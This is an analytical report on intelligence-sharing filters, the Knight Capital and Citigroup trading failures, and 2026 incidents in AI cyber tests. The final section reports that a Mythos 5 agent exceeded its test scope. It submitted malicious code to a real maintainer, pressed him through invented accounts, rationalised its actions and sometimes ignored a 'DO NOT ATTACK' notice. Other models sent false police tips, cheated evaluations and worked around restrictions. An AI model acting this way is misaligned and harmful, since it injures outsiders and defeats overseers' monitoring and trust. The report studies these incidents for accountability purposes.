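The scale became clear only in August 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed American surveillance of Europe. A BND official asked an employee to examine the active internet selectors, who picked out about 2,000 politically sensitive e-mail addresses. A colleague at Bad Aibling searched for government addresses and found some 12,000 selectors covering about two-thirds of EU countries. The BND deactivated both sets. In November, its president, Gerhard Schindler, ordered staff to remove every e-mail address ending in a European country code.

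The BND also had reason to limit its complaints, because it had spied on friendly states itself. When it searched its own selectors that autumn, it found about 2,800 belonging to such states. It had targeted the British embassy in India and the French embassy in Mali, and had listened to American cabinet members who used unprotected phone lines while travelling. It deleted the selectors but kept quiet about them for almost two years. In October 2015, Schindler and a senior government official told the Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel, the PKGr, that the BND had used selectors related to EU and NATO states, according to the panel's public report. The panel later found about 3,300 targets outside the goals the government had set for the BND.

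This makes it hard to treat the BND simply as the injured partner. The NSA broke its agreement with the BND, but the main victims were European governments that had no say in the arrangement. Better software might have protected them from the NSA at Bad Aibling while leaving them exposed to the BND. Graulich was probably right that the affair was most serious as a matter of alliance politics. A joint project on German soil had given the NSA cover for spying on Germany's neighbours, and Germany stood to take much of the blame when those neighbours found out.

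### The halt of 2015 and the change in German law

The NSA's analysts had recorded reasons for their selectors. The BND could read the comments that came with the phone numbers, which is how it spotted the aerospace companies. But the two agencies used different database systems for internet selectors, and the BND could never read the reasons attached to those. Internet selectors made up more than nine in ten of the NSA's selectors.

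In May 2015 the BND stopped using the NSA's internet selectors because they lacked readable justifications, but it continued telephone collection. Internet collection resumed around November, when the NSA was providing a justification for each of about 4.5 million selectors. The halt was effective, but the BND could have demanded these justifications a decade earlier.

Graulich compared the BND to a carrier that transmits other people's content. He argued that nobody in Germany had infringed anyone's rights under German law while computers alone handled the selectors and matches. In his view, NSA employees infringed Germans' rights when they read the results in the United States. He acknowledged that scholars disagreed about how far the German constitution applied abroad and that the Federal Constitutional Court had not settled the question.

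In 2016 the Bundestag passed a law that restricted the BND's use of search terms aimed at EU institutions, member states' public bodies and EU citizens, and required written agreements with foreign partners. Journalists, most of them working abroad, challenged it. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of private telecommunications also binds the BND when it monitors foreigners in other countries. It found the 2016 rules unconstitutional but let them stand until the end of 2021.

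The court allowed the BND to go on working with foreign agencies as long as it kept essential responsibility for the data it collected and analysed. To run a partner's search terms and forward the matches automatically, the BND had to check both the terms and the matches carefully.

A new BND law that took effect on 1 January 2022 regulates cooperation with foreign agencies in more detail, including automated transfers. It also created the Independent Control Council, which includes a court-like body that reviews important surveillance measures before they begin. These rules protect foreigners abroad much more strongly than when the NSA was sending its selectors to Bad Aibling. They also make it harder for the BND to excuse a breach by saying that an ally made the request.

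### What the receiving partner has to see

A justification is useful only if somebody checks it. The 4.5 million internet selectors concerned about 1.2 million people and organisations. A BND employee who spent one minute on each person or organisation would need 20,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. In practice, people can check only a sample, and software has to handle the rest.

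Even a small sample could have revealed the problem. If the 22,024 selectors for EU governments had been spread evenly among the 7.8 million internet selectors, a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about three of them on average, with a 94 per cent chance of at least one. This is a rough estimate, since the NSA added selectors over many years and the mix probably changed. A person would have recognised many government addresses at a glance, as the two BND employees did in 2013. The BND could have noticed the pattern without knowing the NSA's reasons, though it needed them to decide which of those selectors the memorandum allowed.

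Checking the selectors also required knowing which ones belonged together. The NSA sent internet selectors in groups, and the BND separated them so that DAFIS could test each one. This left staff with user names and login data they could no longer connect to anything else. A user name alone rarely reveals a person's nationality, but a German phone number in the same group might.

The BND did not log why it rejected internet selectors, and in 2008 it overwrote part of its telephone database. With a monthly count of rejections by country and type, managers could have seen that the aerospace companies were not an isolated case. Like Canada's agency, the BND lacked full records of what it had passed on.

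A stated reason can be false or hard to understand. An analyst can write "CT", for counter-terrorism, beside almost any address, and BND staff did not understand many of the NSA's abbreviations. In 2007 one of them asked an American colleague what a comment meant and received a list of common abbreviations. A false reason is still more useful than none, because the BND can compare it with the matches. If a selector marked "CT" produces only a ministry's correspondence about trade, the BND can ask about the mismatch, and the NSA can no longer easily call the selector an oversight.

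The reasons for a selector also reveal what an agency is investigating, and the NSA had grounds for caution because the BND had listened to American officials. Agencies that distrust each other might let a small group of cleared staff read the reasons, or limit the project to targets that both are willing to discuss. Graulich thought that such projects should not start until each partner's software could display the other's reasons, because Bad Aibling soon had too many selectors for staff to make up for the reasons they could not read. He also suggested that the BND could have approved European selectors one by one, but recognised that it would have had to distrust the NSA to insist on this, and before 2013 it did not.

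## Trading programs that failed in shared markets: Knight Capital and Citigroup

The Canadian and German intelligence agencies took years to notice what their software was letting through, but on a stock exchange a faulty program can move prices within seconds. Other traders see the effect before they know the cause. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital flooded US markets with orders that its customers had never placed. On 2 May 2022, the bank Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of European shares when it meant to sell $58 million. Both cases involved only rule-based software, and both were what section one called wrong scale failures, in which a system does far too much of something it is permitted to do.

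### Competitors that rely on each other's systems

Knight was a market maker, a firm that uses its own money to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. In 2011 it paid brokers $85.3 million for sending it private investors' orders. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reports that Knight accounted for 29 per cent of US share trading by individuals in early 2012. One broker, Stifel Nicolaus, sent Knight 38 per cent of its market orders (orders to trade at the best available price) in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

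The same firms also compete for business. On the day Knight's software failed, the NYSE launched a program for private investors' orders, partly to take business from Knight, according to *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012). Knight had written new software so that its customers could take part.

A broker usually cannot inspect the software of the market maker it uses. Even a firm that never deals with Knight depends on it indirectly, because traders use the latest price to judge what a share is worth, and a stream of mistaken orders distorts that price. Members of an exchange rely on its rulebook and on regulators to limit how many orders each may send, rather than negotiating limits with each other. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls against erroneous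 orders, to protect other participants as well as themselves.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order settling the case against the firm, describes in detail how the failure happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's automated router split each customer order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. For the NYSE's program, Knight's programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could still run but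 would no longer stop when the order was full.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after customers' orders had been filled.

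Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes from just 212 parent orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew at an even pace, it would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit either, so anyone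 watching had to know it already.

Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then began running on those servers too. Exchange officials took about ten minutes to trace the orders to Knight, and Knight took another ten to find the source, according to *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012), a Reuters report in Arab News.

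The router followed its code, so the failure was mostly in installation and oversight. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented it. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

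### What Knight's partners did

During the error, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading in 75 stocks and helped to move their prices by over 5 per cent. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. This became important when Knight asked to undo its trades, because some of the people on the other side had benefited from them.

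Knight told its market-making clients that morning to send orders for listed shares elsewhere, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. The fund manager Vanguard and the broker E*Trade were among the customers that stopped sending it orders. Knight's share of market-making in Apple fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent by midday on Friday, two days after the failure. Arab News reported that Vanguard and E*Trade resumed sending orders on Monday, after investors agreed to rescue the firm, and that the share was back to 19.4 per cent.

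A large customer could leave Knight and return within days with little harm to itself, which Estonia could hardly do with Ukraine. But if many customers left together, they could destroy the firm. The initial estimate of the loss, $440 million, already exceeded the $365 million in cash that Knight had reported in June. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the loss had led to "a loss of customer and counterparty confidence" and a liquidity crisis that threatened its ability to operate.

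The recovery was also uneven. Knight ran a dark pool, a private market that does not display orders before they trade. High-speed trading firms favoured it over Knight's other platforms. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that the pool did significantly worse than its rivals in August. Professional traders may have been slower to return than retail brokers, although trading also fell at several other dark pools that month.

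Six firms put $400 million into Knight. Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade were brokers that sent it orders, and Getco was a rival market maker. The others were the investment firm Blackstone and the financial companies Jefferies and Stephens. The six had no obligation to help, unlike members of a clearing house, who pay into a default fund in advance to cover each other's failures.

The investors had commercial reasons to rescue Knight. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, an analyst quoted by Financial Planning, pointed out that retail brokers wanted strong competition for their orders, and that the investors might be getting attractive assets cheaply. They received preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, when Knight's ordinary shares were trading at $3.11 even after a steep fall that day. The deal gave them about 73 per cent of the company and three board seats. Knight's existing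 shareholders therefore bore most of the cost of the rescue.

Getco's gain was the most visible. The NYSE temporarily gave it Knight's market-making duties in more than 500 stocks, and the two firms combined in July 2013. Knight's partners quickly resumed working with it, but several of them now owned it, so their return is weak evidence of how far they would have trusted the old management.

### Citigroup and a number in the wrong field

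Citigroup's error began with a person. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes the error almost minute by minute.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London business to sell futures on a world share index. A trader tried to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool for building this basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

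The trader checked the value but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the system used a default price of minus 1. The field displayed −58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Most concerned soft blocks, and the trader dismissed these together with one click. One soft block applied to the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data, its message said only that the system could not find the value. A final pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

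The FCA's figures account for the whole $444 billion.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected before the selling algorithm started | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
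| Actually sold | parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value, and the trader's own cancellation stopped most of the rest. The $1.4 billion already sold was still about 24 times what the trader intended. The selling was done by an algorithm that aimed for the volume-weighted average price by dividing each order into small pieces and spreading them over the day. The FCA found that it worked as Citigroup expected. Selling gradually gave the trader time to notice the error, but the algorithm could not detect that the instruction was absurd.

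At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a separate risk screen. It showed a fast-growing bet of $800 million on a fall in share prices, when it should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on a rise. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10:30.

Citigroup's monitoring staff did not help stop the trades. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that mainly looked after clients. When prices fell, that desk phoned other traders and read the news to find out why, while hundreds of alerts about Citigroup's own orders went unanswered. A second team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the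 trader had cancelled the order.

### Human entry and automated execution

In a statement to Banking Dive, Citigroup described the incident as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". It did begin with one person typing a number into the wrong field, but people are certain to make such mistakes sometimes, and the regulators blamed the bank for a system that let this one reach the market. The FCA said that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped every order, and Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013.

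The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, was harsher because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same large block of shares for a client. An exchange rejected both orders as too big. Staff split up the purchase and sent part of it again, but noticed the rejected sale too late. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. It then began checking orders against exchanges' size limits. The regulator acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors found, but the London desk still had no hard block on baskets four years later.

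On 1 August, Knight's software multiplied correct customer orders, whereas Citigroup's selling software carried out a mistaken instruction as entered. Checking what traders enter would not have helped Knight, and comparing Citigroup's sales with its instructions would have found no discrepancy. The Citigroup trader's situation also differed from that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The trader had more time and could have found the correct total on the screen, even though the system presented its warnings badly.

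### A flash crash in thirteen countries

Citigroup's orders reached exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5 per cent in Denmark, 7 per cent in Finland and 8 per cent in Sweden, before recovering after about seven minutes, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. A sudden fall and recovery like this is called a flash crash. Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022) quoted Martin Munk, a Danish share salesman, as saying that worried clients were calling to ask what was happening. The holiday in London had left fewer buyers to absorb the sales. Other people and programs presumably sold as prices dropped, but the British notices do not show how much of the fall this caused.

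Nasdaq, which runs the main Nordic exchanges, identified Citigroup as the largest seller and tried to call the bank's registered head of trading, who no longer held that job. Nasdaq needed several more calls to find someone who could explain. It learned the cause at 11:09 Stockholm time, more than an hour after the order, and only because it had asked. At 14:08 Citigroup applied to have trades cancelled. Nasdaq told reporters before the market closed that it saw no reason to cancel any, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022).

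Nobody seems to have suspected Citigroup of bad faith, since it admitted the error publicly and lost $48 million. The delay is more a reason to doubt its competence, because the bank could not quickly find its own order and so could not warn its partners.

Regulators took years to penalise Citigroup. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German company a further €12.975 million. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) explains that the company had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for the system's design. Nasdaq's disciplinary committee in Stockholm fined it 6 million Swedish kronor, and the Helsinki committee reprimanded it and fined it €350,000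 in 2025. The British fines alone exceeded the trading loss, but none of the penalties compensated investors who had sold at the bottom.

### Limits before an order reaches the market

Pre-trade limits are checks that a firm's computers apply before sending an order to the market. They can restrict an order's size, its price, or the firm's total exposure. The same limit can be hard, which blocks the order, or soft, which only warns the trader. Citigroup's case shows that a soft limit achieves little when its warning arrives with hundreds of others and the trader can dismiss them all with one button.

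Within two weeks of the crash, Citigroup had added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion and lowered its limit for each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. It also began to block orders larger than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily trading. The limit on how far a share's price can move before selling is suspended returned from 15 to 5 per cent. Citigroup had loosened it when the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, and had never reviewed it.

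These limits still allow large mistakes. A basket 50 times too big would have been worth $2.9 billion, below the new $4 billion limit. Because the algorithm spreads its sales over the day, it would have sold this basket far more slowly than the $444 billion one, and the disruption to the market would probably have been smaller. A tighter limit would catch more errors but also interrupt more genuine large trades. Those interruptions burden the firm, while much of the benefit goes to other members of the exchange, so regulators have good reason to insist on limits.

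A router such as Knight's needs a different check, because it is supposed to send out no more than it receives. If customers have ordered 10,000 shares of a company and the router has already bought 10,000, the next order must be a mistake. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison can catch an error without anyone knowing its cause. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

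### Trading halts and kill switches

If a mistaken order gets past the firm's own limits, the exchange can pause trading. American exchanges began using automatic pauses for individual stocks, called circuit breakers, after the flash crash of May 2010. The SEC explained that a pause gives new buyers and sellers time to arrive and settle on a reasonable price. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said circuit breakers had stopped trading in some stocks during Knight's failure and helped limit the damage, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012).

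A halt protects everyone even when identifying the culprit takes ten minutes, but it responds to the price of only one stock at a time. Nasdaq Stockholm also had guards for individual stocks, as BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported, yet the Swedish index still dropped by 8 per cent. If trading in a stock stops only after a 10 per cent move, a program can push a hundred stocks down by 6 per cent each without triggering a halt.

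A kill switch acts on the faulty system instead. Nasdaq's Nordic rules require every member to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. This is much easier than destroying a stray drone, because the firm has a reliable, unjammed connection to its own computers. The hard part is deciding to use it. Knight had no procedure that told its engineers when to disconnect, so they looked for the fault while the router lost about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting would have left customers' orders unfilled for a while, but Knight sent those customers away anyway.

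Citigroup's trader took about three and a half minutes to get from the risk screen to a successful cancellation. If the selling was steady, about a quarter of the $1.4 billion was sold in that time. Cancelling sooner would have reduced the damage but could not have reversed the sales already made.

### Should the exchange cancel mistaken trades?

Exchanges can cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous", usually because the price was very far from the one just before. In the crash of May 2010, they cancelled only trades at least 60 per cent away from that earlier price. The rules let them choose the threshold during the event, so traders could not tell in advance which trades would stand. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) cited the resulting confusion as a reason to clarify the rules. One exchange's proposal, published by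 govinfo, set the threshold at 30 per cent for large events. Under such a rule, if a faulty program drives up the price of a share that normally trades at $10, trades at $13 or more are cancelled, but a trade at $12.90 stands.

After Knight's failure, the NYSE cancelled trades in only six securities, and only those beyond a stated price, such as $5.91 or above in one of them. The other trades stood. Over the following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would reduce the number of shares it had to buy back, and the SEC refused, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, because "by any definition this was an error". The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) reported his argument that a big mistake by a few people should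 not put a whole firm at risk.

Joyce had a point about proportion. Some of the traders who profited from Knight's losses had been lucky. Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, and its collapse would have hurt customers and employees who had nothing to do with the eighth server.

However, cancellation can protect a careless firm at its counterparties' expense. Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 shares to the faulty program at $11 and immediately buys 1,000 elsewhere at $10.80, for a profit of $200. The price then returns to $10. If the exchange cancels only the sale, the dealer is left with shares that cost $10,800 and are worth $10,000, an $800 loss caused by someone else's error. Markets need dealers to sell when prices are too high, but dealers who expected such cancellations would avoid trading during sudden price moves, which would probably make the moves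 larger.

Letting a firm undo its mistakes also risks moral hazard, because the firm then has less reason to pay a second technician to check its servers. Knight's case gives this argument only limited support, since the firm had no right to a general reversal and stood to lose everything, yet still did not check. The prospect of ruin does little to motivate managers who do not believe the failure can happen, which is why the SEC's rule requires controls in advance.

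A fixed price threshold is a reasonable compromise. Traders can rely on a trade made at a modest discount, and a price twice the normal level gives them some warning that the trade may not stand. The exchange can also act without first deciding who was at fault. However, a firm can still lose more than it can afford by making thousands of mistaken trades at nearly normal prices, as Knight did. Schapiro later said that the SEC had no concrete plan to change the rules because of Knight, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

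### When the trading program uses AI

Neither failure involved a program that learned its behaviour from data, but the rules regulators applied do not depend on that. European law, as quoted by the FCA, defines algorithmic trading as trading where a computer automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. An AI program that chose when to sell would meet this definition, as Citigroup's algorithm did.

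The Helsinki committee's 2025 decision suggests that a bank could not avoid responsibility by blaming its AI. The committee held that a member is liable for all trading that passes through its connection to the exchange, and that members, not the exchange, must design suitable controls. The case concerned a human typing error, so applying the decision to an AI agent that misunderstood its instructions is an inference.

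Some controls would also transfer to AI agents better than others. A limit on a firm's total exposure works however a program reaches its decisions. A firm can compare a router's outgoing orders with the customer orders it received, but an AI agent that decides for itself what to buy has no customer order to compare with. Knight could have retested Power Peg after moving its counter in 2005, but a program that learns while it trades keeps changing, so its owner would have to test it continually or stop it from learning between tests.

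## AI agents that acted on outsiders during tests, 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute found that agents under test had acted against people and companies outside the test. The tests were meant to measure how well the agents could attack simulated computer networks. Laboratories and evaluators usually run such tests together. The laboratory supplies the model, and the evaluator writes the task, sets the conditions and checks the results. Outsiders have not agreed to take part, but an agent with a live internet connection can reach their systems.

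These agents worked out their own steps, including whom to act against, whereas the Patriot's computer and Knight's router followed rules people had written. More of the failure therefore came from the machine itself, although people still decided what the agents could reach.

### The conditions at the UK AI Security Institute

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent was running Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had given the agent a capture-the-flag challenge, which required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The maintainer had no connection to the challenge.

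According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a capable human attacker would. The laboratories let AISI, as a trusted tester, switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in publicly released models. Both were common practice. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

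SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that AISI also mistakenly gave some agents the instructions for an easier version of the challenge. Those instructions put the network the agents needed off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), so these agents seemed to have no permitted way to complete the challenge. AISI thought near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, but some agents with the right instructions also overstepped.

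The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The comparison is rough because the instructions varied between runs. Still, the open connection alone cannot explain why one model overstepped in about a fifth of its runs and five others never did.

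### Who noticed and when others heard

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code while the agent was still running. He warned the maintainer, and the agent argued with him through two accounts. Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was dealing with AI and had begun to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the code.

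AISI's own alert came on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and acknowledged that one could have caught the behaviour sooner.

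By the time AISI published its findings on 4 August, it had told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. SC Media lists the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI among the others AISI contacted. They therefore heard within about a week of the alert, though the public accounts don't make clear who heard first. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past agent runs for earlier cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

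### Two accounts published on the same day

Anthropic and AISI each had an interest in emphasising the other's part in the agent's behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its first public statement, called for wider discussion of how to test agents safely as they become more capable. This drew attention to the testing arrangements, which AISI controlled. AISI admitted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but called the agent's deception new and more severe than it had expected.

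The two organisations dealt with this by sharing the evidence. A few researchers at each could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. Both organisations published their analyses on 23 October. Poland and Ukraine never reached a similar arrangement over Przewodów, although that case involved deaths and military records.

Anthropic's and AISI's accounts agree on the main facts, including that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models and that Anthropic's newer models did much better in simulations. They differ on why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as one of its own, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious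 package to a public software library.

AISI's researchers also examined whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, since its written reasoning had described the maintainer as simulated. Long-running agents save space by replacing their history with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, took the summary from just before the agent submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet access.

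With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four additions to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials. An operator would normally put such a limit in the original instructions, so this test does not show how often Mythos 5 would ignore one placed there. The results do make mistaken identity a poor explanation for the original attack.

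The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it favoured whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was unsound, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training process to test this. Whether training caused the behaviour matters most for deciding the supplier's share of the blame, and the operator still depends on the supplier to find out.

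### Anthropic's own incidents and the cost of late notice

On 30 July, two days after AISI's alert, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had a better reason to treat their targets as simulated than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test, where the internet connection was intentional.

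Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth case from January 2026. It came to light in August because staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

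On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

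In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The complaint is reasonable even though the tip apparently did no damage. When Claude sent the tip, Anthropic could not have known that it would land in spam. If detectives had believed it, they might have spent weeks on it or questioned an innocent person, and the police could not easily have discovered that a machine had invented it. Late notice gives the injured party more work to undo and leaves them making decisions based on false information in the meantime.

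A company can report only what it has noticed, so reporting incidents sooner depends partly on better monitoring. Motivated reasoning by the agent makes monitoring harder. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. A monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasons has the same weakness as a BND employee who relies on the "CT" beside a selector. Checking which outside systems the agent contacted would be a useful second test, because it does not depend on the agent's explanation.

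The police did not need to know why Claude had sent the tip, so a two-line message saying it was false would have been enough. A company that finds an error may want to investigate before contacting anyone, because a hasty account can be wrong, but a fuller explanation could have followed.

### Responsibility among three parties

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, lists Anthropic and OpenAI as developers of the systems in AISI's test, AISI as the deployer, and software developers, maintainers and GitHub users among those harmed. The listing does not apportion blame. The Record reported that this run of incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

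AISI could have protected the maintainer by blocking the connection, whichever model it was testing. Anthropic could probably have done so by supplying a model that stayed within the limits of its task. Either measure might have been enough, so each organisation can point to the precaution the other did not take.

The case against the operator is stronger on protecting outsiders. AISI decided what the agent could reach and was the only party able to stop it mid-run. It had also relied on the models' training more than its own findings justified. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The cheating was much less serious than attacking an outsider, but it was a warning that models might not stay within the intended task. AISI later accepted that containment should not depend on a model choosing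 to respect its boundaries.

The supplier still bears some responsibility, because an operator cannot inspect how a laboratory trained its model. The other models did better with the same open connection, which suggests that Mythos 5 had a particular problem. A laboratory that lets a tester remove its filters should at least tell the tester what it knows about how the model behaves without them. The public accounts do not make clear how much Anthropic knew about this problem before July.

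The maintainer cares less about how blame is divided than about having someone explain what happened and clean up. That duty fits best with whoever holds the records, which in the British test was AISI. When Anthropic found four incidents of its own in transcripts, it notified the affected parties, even though another organisation had built the test environments.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so there was little to compensate. However, it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Demir and the maintainer were among those people, and neither knew they were part of a government test.

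### Did later models behave better?

AISI built a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios to see whether models other than Mythos 5 had the same problem. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi et al.).

| Developer | Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
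| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

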